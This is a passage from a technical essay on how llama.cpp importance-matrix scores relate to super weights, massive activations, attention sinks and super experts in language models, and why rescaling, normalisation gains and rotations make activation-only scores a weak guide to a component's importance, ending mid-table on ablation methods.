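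| | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ(Act²) | 4.25 | 863.54 | 7.48 | 905.56 |
| Highest score | 3.66 | 849.51 | 0.03 | 75.83 |
| Highest score as share of sum | 86% | 98.4% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Normalised entropy | 12.0% | 1.6% | 97.7% | 84.0% |
| Channels counted by ZD | 2 | 1 | 753 | 28 |

In layer 3's ffn_down, one of the 13,824 channels holds nearly all of Σ(Act²), and the entropy is equivalent to that of 1.17 equally active channels. Σ(Act²) still ranks the tensor only 70th among the 280 rows of the printout, or 26th if each repeated input vector counts once. Most of the rows above it have thousands of moderately active channels. Normalised entropy ranks it first, well ahead of layer 0's ffn_down. Ranking by the highest single score would also put it first, since the next highest in the printout is layer 38's 75.83.

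Apple, where Yu and colleagues did their research, published an index of super weights. For Llama 2 13B it lists one, in this same tensor, at row 4743 and column 7678. The extreme channel in ubergarm's printout is therefore probably channel 7678, though the printout contains no channel numbers to confirm this. The printout also comes from the chat version, while the index lists the base model, but Yu and colleagues found that further training for chat left the coordinates unchanged in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The importance-matrix file could settle the question, because it stores the scores in channel order.

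Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the layer in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They looked for where extreme values first enter the main vector and identified the eighth half-layer in Llama 2 13B, counting each layer's attention and feed-forward halves separately. This is the feed-forward half of layer 3 in llama.cpp's numbering.

The printout may also show where the model removes the extreme values. Sun and colleagues found that late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 13B, these are numbers 78 and 79 when the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer are counted separately. Number 78 is the feed-forward half of layer 38, whose ffn_down has the second-highest single score in the printout and the lowest entropy of any ffn_down tensor after layer 3.

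Low entropy suggests that a layer has a super weight but doesn't prove it. In layer 0, the largest channel holds 86% of the sum, but the index lists no super weight there. If the weights in that channel's column are of ordinary size, the input spike produces no comparable spike in the output. Layer 0's activations are also much smaller than layer 3's. If the extreme activation occurs only on the first token of each 512-token chunk, layer 3's score of 849.51 corresponds to an activation of √(849.51 × 512), or about 660, and layer 0's score corresponds to one of about 43.

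The first position in the text probably helps cause extreme activations. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary of Llama 2 13B, and 99.65% of them produced extreme values when placed first. *House of Cards* (2024) found the position just as important in Mistral-7B. Without a beginning-of-text marker, the extreme values appeared at the first full stop, but adding the marker moved them to the start.

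The layer 3 score therefore depends on how the tool splits the text. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, first tokens would be sixteen times rarer and the score would fall to about 53. If the other sums stayed the same, the tensor would drop from 70th place to around 220th, even though the model and the activation had not changed.

### Rounding the super weight

Rounding a super weight should do far less harm than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied the weight by factors from 0 to 3, and the best factor raised accuracy only from 70.1 to 70.5 in Llama-7B. A rounding error of a few per cent should therefore matter very little. The super weight is also likely to be the largest in its block, so rounding distorts the other weights in the block more.

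The effect of block size fits this account. With plain 4-bit rounding, Llama-7B still averaged 69.6 with blocks of 8 by 8 weights, but 66.2 with blocks of 64 by 64, in which each outlier coarsens the grid for many more weights. Yu and colleagues got better results from large blocks by clipping the outliers before rounding and then restoring the super weight at 16 bits.

llama.cpp has no special treatment for super weights, but its importance matrix should protect this one. In layer 3 of Llama-2-13B-chat, the extreme channel's score is more than 800,000 times the average of the others. In every row, the quantiser will therefore choose the scale of one block mainly to suit the weight in that channel, at the expense of the other 31. Only one of the 5,120 weights in the column is the listed super weight, but the scores cannot distinguish it from the rest.

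Q4_K_M also helps by giving extra bits to early ffn_down tensors, which contain the listed super weights of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Super weights might also cause the "craziness" in early ffn_down tensors that llama.cpp's January 2024 code guards against, though the code comment doesn't give a reason for it.

Rounding activations is riskier, because one extreme value can make the rounding steps coarser for a whole vector. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits raised Llama-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83. Keeping the super activation at 16 bits lowered it to 5.74, while SmoothQuant, which rescales every channel using calibration text, reached 5.71. Keeping the super activation at 16 bits barely helped Mistral-7B, lowering its perplexity from 5.32 to 5.31, compared with 5.25 before rounding.

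### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment on ten models. For five, they report using the coordinates Yu and colleagues published. For the other five, they removed the two largest weights in ffn_down.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
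|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published coordinates | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | published coordinates | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | published coordinates | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | published coordinates | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | published coordinates | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | size | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
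| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | size | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | size | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

The first five models collapsed, and the other five showed no measurable change. Weight size is a poor guide to whether a weight is critical. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B does just as well without them.

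Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their experiment cannot support this, because they chose the weights in the five unaffected models by a method that Yu and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable. Those models could have super weights that nobody has removed. To test this, researchers would need to look for input and output spikes in the same five models.

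It is also partly unclear where the published coordinates came from. Apple's index does not include Llama-3-8B, and it lists four super weights for OLMo-7B, while the paper reports removing only two. Elsewhere, the paper describes the OLMo coordinates as chosen by size. Removing only half of the listed weights might help explain why OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Subramanian and colleagues instead point out that a badly damaged model can still pick the most likely of four fixed answers.

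Yu and colleagues used a single prompt, so their spikes might have depended on it. Subramanian and colleagues strengthened this part of the finding by running 1,000 passages from Wikitext-2 through OLMo-1B. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every passage, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63%. Apple's index lists two super weights for this model, both in layer 1, but the nine positions extend from layer 1 to layer 12. A position may therefore spike consistently without holding a critical weight, but Subramanian and colleagues did not test this by removing the nine weights one at a time.

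They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B by training only the weights they had classed as super weights. Training 4,096 of them reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 60.7% to 26.3%, which is about chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen ffn_down weights raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. Weights that are essential to a model may therefore be poor choices for fine-tuning.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

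The super activation is an example of what Mingjie Sun and three co-authors named massive activations in 2024. By their definition, a model has them if the largest value in the main vector exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size. Massive activations appear in a few fixed coordinates and on few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark. They stay nearly constant through the middle layers and disappear near the end.

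Sun and colleagues explain how a feed-forward layer can produce such values, using Llama 2 7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed calculation every time and moves the token's vector towards a particular direction. In the feed-forward layer that follows, certain neurons have gate and up weights that point in almost the same direction. If the two sets of weights were identical, the gate and up values would be equal, so values of 5 would give an activation of about 25, and values of 26 would give about 676. A modest input is therefore enough to produce an activation like the 660 estimated above. A large weight in ffn_down then carries the result into the main vector.

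The values that later layers add to the same coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the massive activation survives until a late layer cancels it. However, the normalisation before each half of a layer changes what the tensors receive. For example, it turns the invented vectors (1000, 1, −2, 1) and (1000, −1, 1, 3) into almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). The attention calculation therefore receives nearly identical inputs for tokens with massive activations, whatever word they represent.

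This gives the attention heads a fixed target. A head whose queries match it will put most of its attention there on any text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe sinks as a way for a head to do almost nothing. The values at these tokens are close to zero, so a head that attends mainly to them adds little to the main vector.

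Normalisation also largely hides massive activations from an importance matrix. A normalised vector in Llama-2-13B-chat has 5,120 coordinates and a mean square of 1, so no squared coordinate can exceed 5,120. If one token in 512 has a massive activation, it adds at most 10 to a channel's score, before the learned normalisation weights scale it. In ubergarm's printout, the highest attn_q score is 25.1 in layer 4, just after the extreme values enter the main vector, but it was already 22.4 in layer 1. Massive activations leave a clear trace instead at the input of ffn_down, which the model does not normalise.

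### Removing massive activations

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. In a separate test, they replaced the activations with their average values from other texts. The table gives perplexities on Wikitext.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
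| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The average works as well as the real value because the value hardly varies from text to text. It behaves like a constant built into the model and carries almost no information about the current text, but some models cannot function without it.

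The size of a model's extreme activations does not predict whether setting them to zero will harm it. Gemma 3's extreme activations exceed 65,536, roughly the upper limit of the usual 16-bit format, and can cause numerical errors. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by only 0.03 in the 12-billion-parameter version, but from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter version. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which cases are harmful. In the harmful cases, the values tended to rise quickly in the first layers, stay flat and fall quickly at the end, but there were exceptions.

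Owen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse without their massive activations, so Subramanian and colleagues probably just removed the wrong two large weights from each model in the replication. Gemma-2-9B works almost as well without its massive activations, so it is a better candidate for a model with no super weight.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested whether disturbing the three coordinates with the largest activations does more damage than disturbing any other three. Li held those coordinates at a fixed value, either zero or their median, throughout the model, and did the same with three random coordinates as a control. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and the attention figures are the share of attention that goes to the first token.

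| Model | Loss, original | Loss, massive coordinates fixed | First-token attention, original | First-token attention, massive coordinates fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Fixing random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18, so the damage is specific to the massive ones. Fixing those in Llama-3-8B raised the loss above 11.8, the value a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The attention sink also disappeared in Llama-3-8B, but it remained in GPT-2 and Pythia even though they too stopped predicting well, so losing the sink cannot explain the damage in all three models. Li links the difference to the models' types of normalisation and position encoding, but this explanation is tentative because the study covered only three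 models and eight passages of text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues got the same result for Llama-3-8B with a narrower change, removing only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. No massive activation formed, and the share of heads with at least 30% of their attention on that token fell from 85–100% to zero.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention sinks persist after they remove a super weight. The two findings may be compatible, because a quarter of the super activation remains. Suppose a main vector has 4,096 coordinates, one of size 1,000 and the others of size 1. The large coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the squared length. It would still account for 94% if it were cut to 250, so the normalised vector would hardly change.

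A model can also perform well without ever developing massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation reached 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second normalisation after each half of a layer reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. A variant of that design reached only 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Both modified models kept their attention sinks. A finished model therefore collapses after removal because it has come to rely on such values, not because language modelling requires them.

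The same experiments suggest why some models may have no super weight. When Sun and colleagues replaced the gated feed-forward layer with a single linear layer, spikes still appeared, but they were smaller (up to 688) and built up gradually over many layers, so no single weight would account for them.

Slightly weakening massive activations can even improve accuracy. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the layer where massive activations emerge and all later layers, and zeroed the coordinates entering attention that had the largest normalisation weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 53.8 to 54.3, and on the science questions in ARC-Challenge from 86.7 to 87.5. The attention sinks weakened but did not disappear.

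### Super experts

In models with routed experts, a few experts can produce the massive activations. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) record the largest output of each expert's ffn_down. They call an expert a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output is both in the top 0.5% for the model and more than a tenth of the overall maximum.

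Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among 6,144, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, and the next expert reaches only 63.5. Su and colleagues found the same experts on web text, Wikipedia, mathematics and code, both before and after chat training. When they switched off all three, the massive activations disappeared. The table shows average accuracy with super experts, without them, and with randomly chosen experts removed. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on harder reasoning problems, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

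| Model | Super experts | Original | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Perplexity greatly understates the damage to DeepSeek-R1. It rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, while the share of Math-500 test problems the model solved fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. A small error at each token may be enough to make a long chain of reasoning fail, but Su and colleagues did not test that explanation.

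An expert's layer matters as well as the size of its output. Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme values, so a ranking by output size alone would put them alongside the super experts. Su and colleagues consider them less significant because they do not create massive activations.

How often the router uses an expert is an equally poor guide. Super experts act most strongly on the tokens that become attention sinks, which make up a tiny part of any text. A tool that deletes the least-used experts could therefore remove one that the whole model depends on. llama.cpp counts tokens separately for each expert, which happens to help here. If an expert receives one token in sixteen, a single spike raises its score sixteen times as much as it would in a tensor that processes every token.

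A prefix placed before the text can keep super experts from producing extreme outputs. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) measured the largest outputs of three super experts in a Qwen model on 200 test examples, and all three stayed below 1 with one learned prefix. The prefix may have taken over the role of the first token, much as the beginning-of-text marker did in Mistral-7B. An importance matrix made from ordinary text would then contain a spike that never occurs when the model runs with its prefix.

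## Why can a component with a large score matter little?

An importance score depends partly on the scale of a model's activations, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the score a hundred times as large. Other changes that preserve the output can raise or lower entropy and the share of active channels. Even at a fixed scale, a large activation may be the same on every token, and a small one may determine which of two words the model chooses.

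### The objections of April 2025

jukofyork's suspicion that EAddario's first ranking followed the growth of the main vector came with a second objection. If it was right, the ranking would not account for errors from an early layer that accumulate on the way to the final output. This matters for a ranking that puts layer 0's ffn_down last, because every later layer works on whatever errors layer 0 makes.

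EAddario replied that the tool squares "the value of the corresponding weight" as the model runs, so the scores reflect errors indirectly. compilade corrected this, explaining that the tool squares activations and that the weights play no part until quantisation. compilade therefore doubted that activations alone could show which layers need more precision. Debian's copy of the tool's source code, *imatrix.cpp*, confirms that the tool uses the weight tensor only for its name and dimensions.

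EAddario at first defended the average as a reasonable proxy, given how llama.cpp uses the scores in quantisation, but conceded the point about growth a day later. On 13 April, EAddario accepted that covariance, LIM or the gradient of the loss would be better measures. Existing files don't contain the data for them, so EAddario now defended the sum of the scores only as an "arguably suboptimal" but usable proxy. A higher sum meant a "busier" tensor that contributed more to later computations, and the test on DeepSeek's model seemed to confirm this.

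The practical part of this defence is reasonable, since the sum takes almost no time to calculate and people already had the files. The inference from "busier" to "contributes more" is weak, because a channel's contribution is its activation times its weights, and the file contains only the activation.

### Multiplying a channel by ten

AWQ relies on the fact that multiplying a channel's activation by c and dividing its weights by c leaves the tensor's output unchanged. The channel's importance score, however, changes by a factor of c² because it is an average of squared activations. In a gated feed-forward layer, multiplying a neuron's row of ffn_up by c and dividing its column of ffn_down by c has this effect. The neuron's row of ffn_gate must stay unchanged because SiLU's output is not proportional to its input.

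The table shows a neuron with a steady activation of 2 and two nonzero weights in its column, before and after such a change with c = 10.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 20 |
| Weights in the column | 0.5 and −0.3 | 0.05 and −0.03 |
| Added to the main vector | 1.0 and −0.6 | 1.0 and −0.6 |
| Importance score | 4 | 400 |
| Score × sum of squared weights | 1.36 | 1.36 |

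A small rescaling can overturn a real ranking. In the ffn_down tensor of layer 30 in Llama-2-13B-chat, the mean score is 0.0172 and the highest is 0.5803. With c = 6, a neuron with the mean score would reach 0.62 and rank first among 13,824. Applying c = 10 to all of the layer's neurons would raise the tensor's Σ(Act²) from 237 to 23,744, eighteen times the highest sum in ubergarm's printout. Neither rescaling would change the model's output, apart from tiny floating-point differences.

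The file does not record c, so no formula based on the scores alone can correct for this. The objection compilade raised therefore applies to neurons within one tensor as well as to comparisons between tensors.

Scores that multiply activations by weights don't have this problem, as the last row of the table shows. The factors c² and 1/c² cancel. Wanda's pruning score is of this kind. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, use a similar score for whole neurons. They multiply a neuron's average activation ā by its ffn_down column w and take the length of the result:

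$$\lVert \bar a\,w\rVert_2=|\bar a|\,\lVert w\rVert_2$$

For the neuron in the table, the formula gives 2 × 0.583 = 1.17 before the change and 20 × 0.0583 = 1.17 after it. However, it averages signed activations, so a neuron that alternates between 3 and −3 scores zero. Using the mean square instead would avoid this.

An experiment with a small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, suggests that including the weights in the ranking can help in practice. In *HydraLLM*, Kemme, Haberer and colleagues (2026) built a version that can run at a quarter, half or three quarters of its full width by keeping only the highest-ranked main-vector coordinates, attention heads and neurons. They compared rankings based on the size of the activations, on each unit's share of its component's output (CETT), and on the variance of an activation combined with the strength of the weights that receive it (VxC). The table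 gives perplexities on Shakespeare's plays before and after about a billion tokens of further training. The full model had a perplexity of 49.0 before that training.

| Ranking | Half width, before | Half width, after | Quarter width, before | Quarter width, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 1.1 million | 77.4 | 169 million | 123.9 |
| Activation size | 379,000 | 71.9 | 8.45 million | 110.1 |
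| CETT | 2,430 | 71.6 | 37,200 | 106.6 |
| VxC | 4.87 million | 71.7 | 38.0 million | 118.1 |

The CETT version also ranked the main vector's coordinates by activation size, so it differs from the activation-size version only in how it ranks heads and neurons. Before training, CETT did far better, but all of these reduced models were useless. After training, it led by 3% at quarter width and by almost nothing at half width. VxC also takes the weights into account, yet at half width it initially did worse than no reordering. Including the weights solves the problem of units but doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

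### Inputs that come from normalisation

The sums for attn_q and every other tensor whose input comes directly from normalisation depend heavily on the learned normalisation weights. The derivation below follows from the definition of the normalisation and does not come from a published source.

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use root mean square normalisation, or RMSNorm. It divides each coordinate h_i of the main vector by the root mean square of all N coordinates, and then multiplies the result by a learned weight g_i, called a gain:

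$$x_i=g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Dividing by g_i, squaring and adding up over the coordinates gives

$$\sum_i\frac{x_i^2}{g_i^2}=\frac{\sum_i h_i^2}{\frac1N\sum_j h_j^2}=N$$

This holds for every token, so it also holds for the averages. If s_i is a channel's importance score, the sum of s_i/g_i² is also N. (RMSNorm adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the total very slightly smaller.)

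Suppose the main vector has two coordinates, 3 and 4, and the gains are 0.5 and 2. Dividing each coordinate by the root mean square and squaring the results gives 0.72 and 1.28, which add up to 2. Multiplying these by the squared gains, 0.25 and 4, gives 0.18 and 5.12, so the token adds 5.30 to the sum. A main vector ten times as long, with coordinates 30 and 40, also gives 5.30. Swapping the coordinates to 4 and 3 gives 3.20. The text can therefore affect Σ(Act²) by changing which coordinates are large, but only between N times the smallest squared gain and N times the largest.

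The eleven highest-ranked tensors in EAddario's first example all receive normalised inputs, so growth of the main vector can't have directly raised their scores. The gains must account for much of the difference between those scores. The output tensor's average score was 15.5 times the second-ranked tensor's, which corresponds to typical gains about four times as large.

The square root of the mean score gives the typical gain, with larger coordinates counting for more. In Llama-2-13B-chat, it rises from 0.06 for attn_q in layer 0 to 0.51 in layer 30. jukofyork could still be right indirectly, because a layer has to add more to a longer main vector to change its direction by the same amount, and training can make it add more by increasing the gains.

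The gains can also be moved into the tensors that follow by multiplying each column of weights by the corresponding g_i and then setting the gain to 1. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this as the first step of a pruning method. In Llama-2-13B-chat, it would give 200 of the 280 rows in the printout the same sum, 5,120. Those rows could no longer be ranked by their sums, although the model would behave exactly as before.

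The remaining 80 rows belong to attn_output and ffn_down, whose inputs do not come directly from a normalisation. Their sums have no fixed total and can vary greatly from token to token, so one extreme channel could make up nearly all of the sum for layer 3's ffn_down. These sums reflect something the model computes, but they also depend on arbitrary units. Rescaling ffn_up changes the sum for ffn_down, and rescaling attn_v changes the sum for attn_output.

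### Rotating the coordinates

A rotation describes the same vector along different axes. If R is a rotation matrix and Rᵀ is its transpose, then RᵀR is the identity, and a tensor W gives the same output from rotated inputs if its weights are rotated to match:

$$W x=(W R^{\top})(R\,x)$$

One such rotation replaces the input (a, b, c, d) with (a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2. This is a small Hadamard rotation, which uses only additions, subtractions and a common scale. The table shows the result of applying it to a tensor whose input is (2, 0, 0, 0) on every token.

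| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One row of weights | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 2 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Importance scores | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Σ(Act²) | 4 | 4 |
| Share active | 25% | 100% |
| Normalised entropy | 0% | 100% |
| ZD score | 25% | 0% |
| Sum of score × squared weight | 36 | 12 |

Rotating the activations leaves Σ(Act²) unchanged, because rotation preserves length, but it changes every statistic that describes how the sum is spread across channels. For any set of inputs, some rotation makes all the scores equal, so a low entropy always depends on the choice of axes. How much a rotation changes these statistics also depends on the products of activations from different channels, which an importance matrix does not store.

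Rotation can also change weight × activation scores, as the last row shows. Gu and colleagues define a weight's importance as its square times the channel's summed squared activations, and state that rotation preserves the total importance of a tensor's weights. This is true when the rotation acts on the tensor's outputs, but their formula does not guarantee it for inputs. In the example, the total falls to a third while the output stays at 6.

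Engineers use rotations to raise entropy for quantisation and to lower it for pruning. Quantisation methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant spread extreme values over many coordinates, which makes activations easier to round. *GyRot* (2026) explains that the inverse rotation can be built into the weights. DenoiseRotator instead learns rotations that lower the entropy of the weights' importance, so that half the weights can be removed with less damage. Gu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 70B, using the pruning method SparseGPT to remove two of every four neighbouring weights, and perplexity rose by 3.4 instead of 8.1. In both cases, rotation alone doesn't change the function the model computes.

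Some vectors in a model are easier to rotate than others. The main vector can be rotated once the gains have moved into the tensors, because RMSNorm without gains depends only on the vector's length. Gu and colleagues also rotate the values that pass from attn_v to attn_output. Neurons are harder to rotate because SiLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input can change the length of its output. SiLU turns (2, 0) into (1.76, 0), which has length 1.76. Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 1.41), which SiLU turns into (1.14, 1.14), with length 1.61. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) states the general condition that a rotation can pass through a hidden layer only if the activation function is unaffected by it.

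The entropy of ffn_down's inputs is therefore better evidence about the model itself than the entropy of attn_q's inputs. A program can still rotate ffn_down's inputs after the activation function, but it must do so for every token while the model runs. For 4,096 channels, the fast method that *GyRot* describes needs about 49,000 operations, compared with 16.8 million for an ordinary matrix multiplication. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reduces the work further by rotating small blocks of channels separately, although rotating the full vector suppresses outliers strongly.

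Evenly spread scores don't guarantee that activations are easy to round. *SignRot* (2026) studies tokens in which one massive activation dominates. A Hadamard rotation copies this activation into every coordinate at the same size but with either sign, so the values form separate clusters instead of one compact range. Such tokens are rare, but they greatly increase the rounding error in the layer where they first appear. Their normalised entropy would be close to 100% after rotation, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. *SignRot* avoids the problem by flipping the signs of selected coordinates, and reaches a perplexity of 5.88 with Llama 3 70B.

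### Steady activations and small ones

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on every token, and another has an activation of 2 on French tokens and 0 on English ones. On a text that is half French and half English, their scores are 100 and 2. But the first neuron makes the same contribution for every token, so it carries no information about the text, and a fixed vector added to the layer's output could replace it. Only the second neuron can help later layers tell the languages apart.

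An importance matrix stores only the mean square of a neuron's activations, which is the variance plus the squared average. A neuron with a variance of 0 and a squared average of 100 therefore scores 100, while one with a variance of 1 and a squared average of 1 scores 2, even though the first neuron's activation never changes. In July 2025, in the discussion of EAddario's second request, jukofyork similarly suggested that the mean distance a vector moves between layers was probably not very interesting, but that the variance of that distance could indicate how rich the transformation was.

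Variance alone would also be a poor measure of importance. It gives the steady neuron a score of zero, although deleting it would remove a constant that later layers may depend on. The nearly constant massive activations of Llama-2-7B are an extreme case. Using variance might be one reason VxC did so badly before retraining, but Kemme and colleagues did not test this.

Small activations can matter because a language model often chooses between close alternatives. Suppose the model's final scores for "yes" and "no" are 5.00 and 4.95, and all other tokens are negligible. One neuron, with an activation of 0.1 and an importance score of 0.01, adds 0.1 to the final score for "yes" and nothing to the one for "no". Another, with an activation of 20 and an importance score of 400, adds 20 to both. Removing the second neuron has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between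 final scores. Removing the first lowers "yes" to 4.90, and the model answers "no".

In this example, the probability of "yes" falls only from 51.2% to 48.8%, a KL divergence of about 0.001. That is similar to the average for Llama 3 8B stored as Q8_0, a quantisation that changes the most probable token at 2.3% of positions. At many of these positions, either token may be acceptable, for example if they are synonyms, but a change from "yes" to "no" can reverse an answer. Neither the neuron's score nor the average KL divergence distinguishes these two cases.

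jukofyork also described directions that an input rarely matches but that add an important contribution when it does. Averaging over a text hides these too. An activation of 5 on one token in ten thousand gives a score of 0.0025, a hundredth of the score of a steady activation of 0.5. Hinostroza and colleagues prove a comparable result for whole layers: a layer can have an arbitrarily low score based on cosine similarity and still be crucial to the model's performance.

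### Equal errors in one tensor

The scores are still valid for the purpose llama.cpp introduced them for. Within one tensor whose coordinates are fixed, they rank channels by how much a rounding error of a given size matters, provided that errors in different channels are independent.

The earlier rescaling example is consistent with this. An error of 0.02 in the original weight of 0.5 moves the output by 0.04. The same error in the rescaled weight of 0.05 moves it by 0.40, so the squared output error is a hundred times as large, matching the ratio between the scores of 4 and 400. The two versions of the neuron contribute equally to the output before quantisation, but quantisation can affect them very differently. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the weight of 0.5 is represented exactly, while the weight of 0.05 becomes either 0 or 0.10, which removes or doubles its contribution.

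If every weight in a block becomes ten times smaller, however, the block's scale can shrink by the same factor. The rounding errors are then ten times smaller too, and the increase in the scores cancels out:

$$(100\,C_{ii})\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{10}\Big)^2=C_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$$

This is how tensor C in the earlier bit-allocation example could have the largest Σ(Act²) but the smallest error. EAddario appeals to how llama.cpp uses the scores in quantisation. That supports using them to choose scales within a tensor, where the program has the weights and can calculate the errors, but not to rank tensors by activations alone.

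EAddario's later method measures the rounding errors, but by default it also prioritises certain tensor types. In the tests for llama.cpp's pull request 15550, about a third of the 96 winning mixes did better when EAddario turned that prioritisation off.

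## Do the scores agree with experiments that change the component?

Activation size is a poor guide to which few neurons produce a particular answer. Setting the ten neurons with the largest activations to zero barely changed how Llama-7B answered factual questions, while zeroing ten neurons chosen for their effect on the right answer more than halved that answer's probability. Activation size works better for choosing thousands of neurons to remove with limited harm to the model. Experiments are stronger evidence than scores, but their results depend on what replaces the removed activation and which output the researchers measure.

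### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, which removes the neuron's whole contribution. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many texts, which keeps the constant part of the contribution and removes the part that depends on the input. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another text drawn at random, which also removes information about the current input but uses a value the neuron really takes.

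Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value from a second text that differs from the first in one chosen respect. A researcher might run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and copy the neuron's activation into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". This tests whether the neuron carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Suppose a neuron adds half its activation to the final score for "Paris", and its activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt is 12.

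| Intervention | New activation | Fall in the score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 6 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, one draw | 9 | 1.5 |
| Patching from the Colosseum prompt | 4 | 4 |

Zero ablation has the largest effect, at 6 points, but the neuron adds 5 of those points on an average text, regardless of topic. For the massive activations of Llama-2-7B, only zero ablation does any harm.

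### Activation × gradient

Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so testing them all on a single prompt would take 458,752 runs. A gradient gives an estimate for every neuron from one forward and one backward pass. If f(a) is the output when the neuron's activation is a, and f′(a) is the slope at that point, then following the slope back to zero gives

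$$f(a)-f(0)\approx a\,f'(a)$$

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, derive this estimate for the probability of an answer. The estimate is (a − m) f′(a), where m is the average activation for mean ablation and the activation from the other prompt for patching. Multiplying an activation by ten divides its gradient by ten, so the estimate, unlike importance scores, does not depend on the activation's arbitrary units.

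The approximation works if the output changes almost linearly as the activation goes from its value, a, to zero. Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and "no", one neuron adds its activation to the score for "yes", and the two scores are otherwise equal. The probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and removing the neuron changes it to 0.5.

| Activation | Probability of "yes" | Actual fall | Activation × gradient |
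|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
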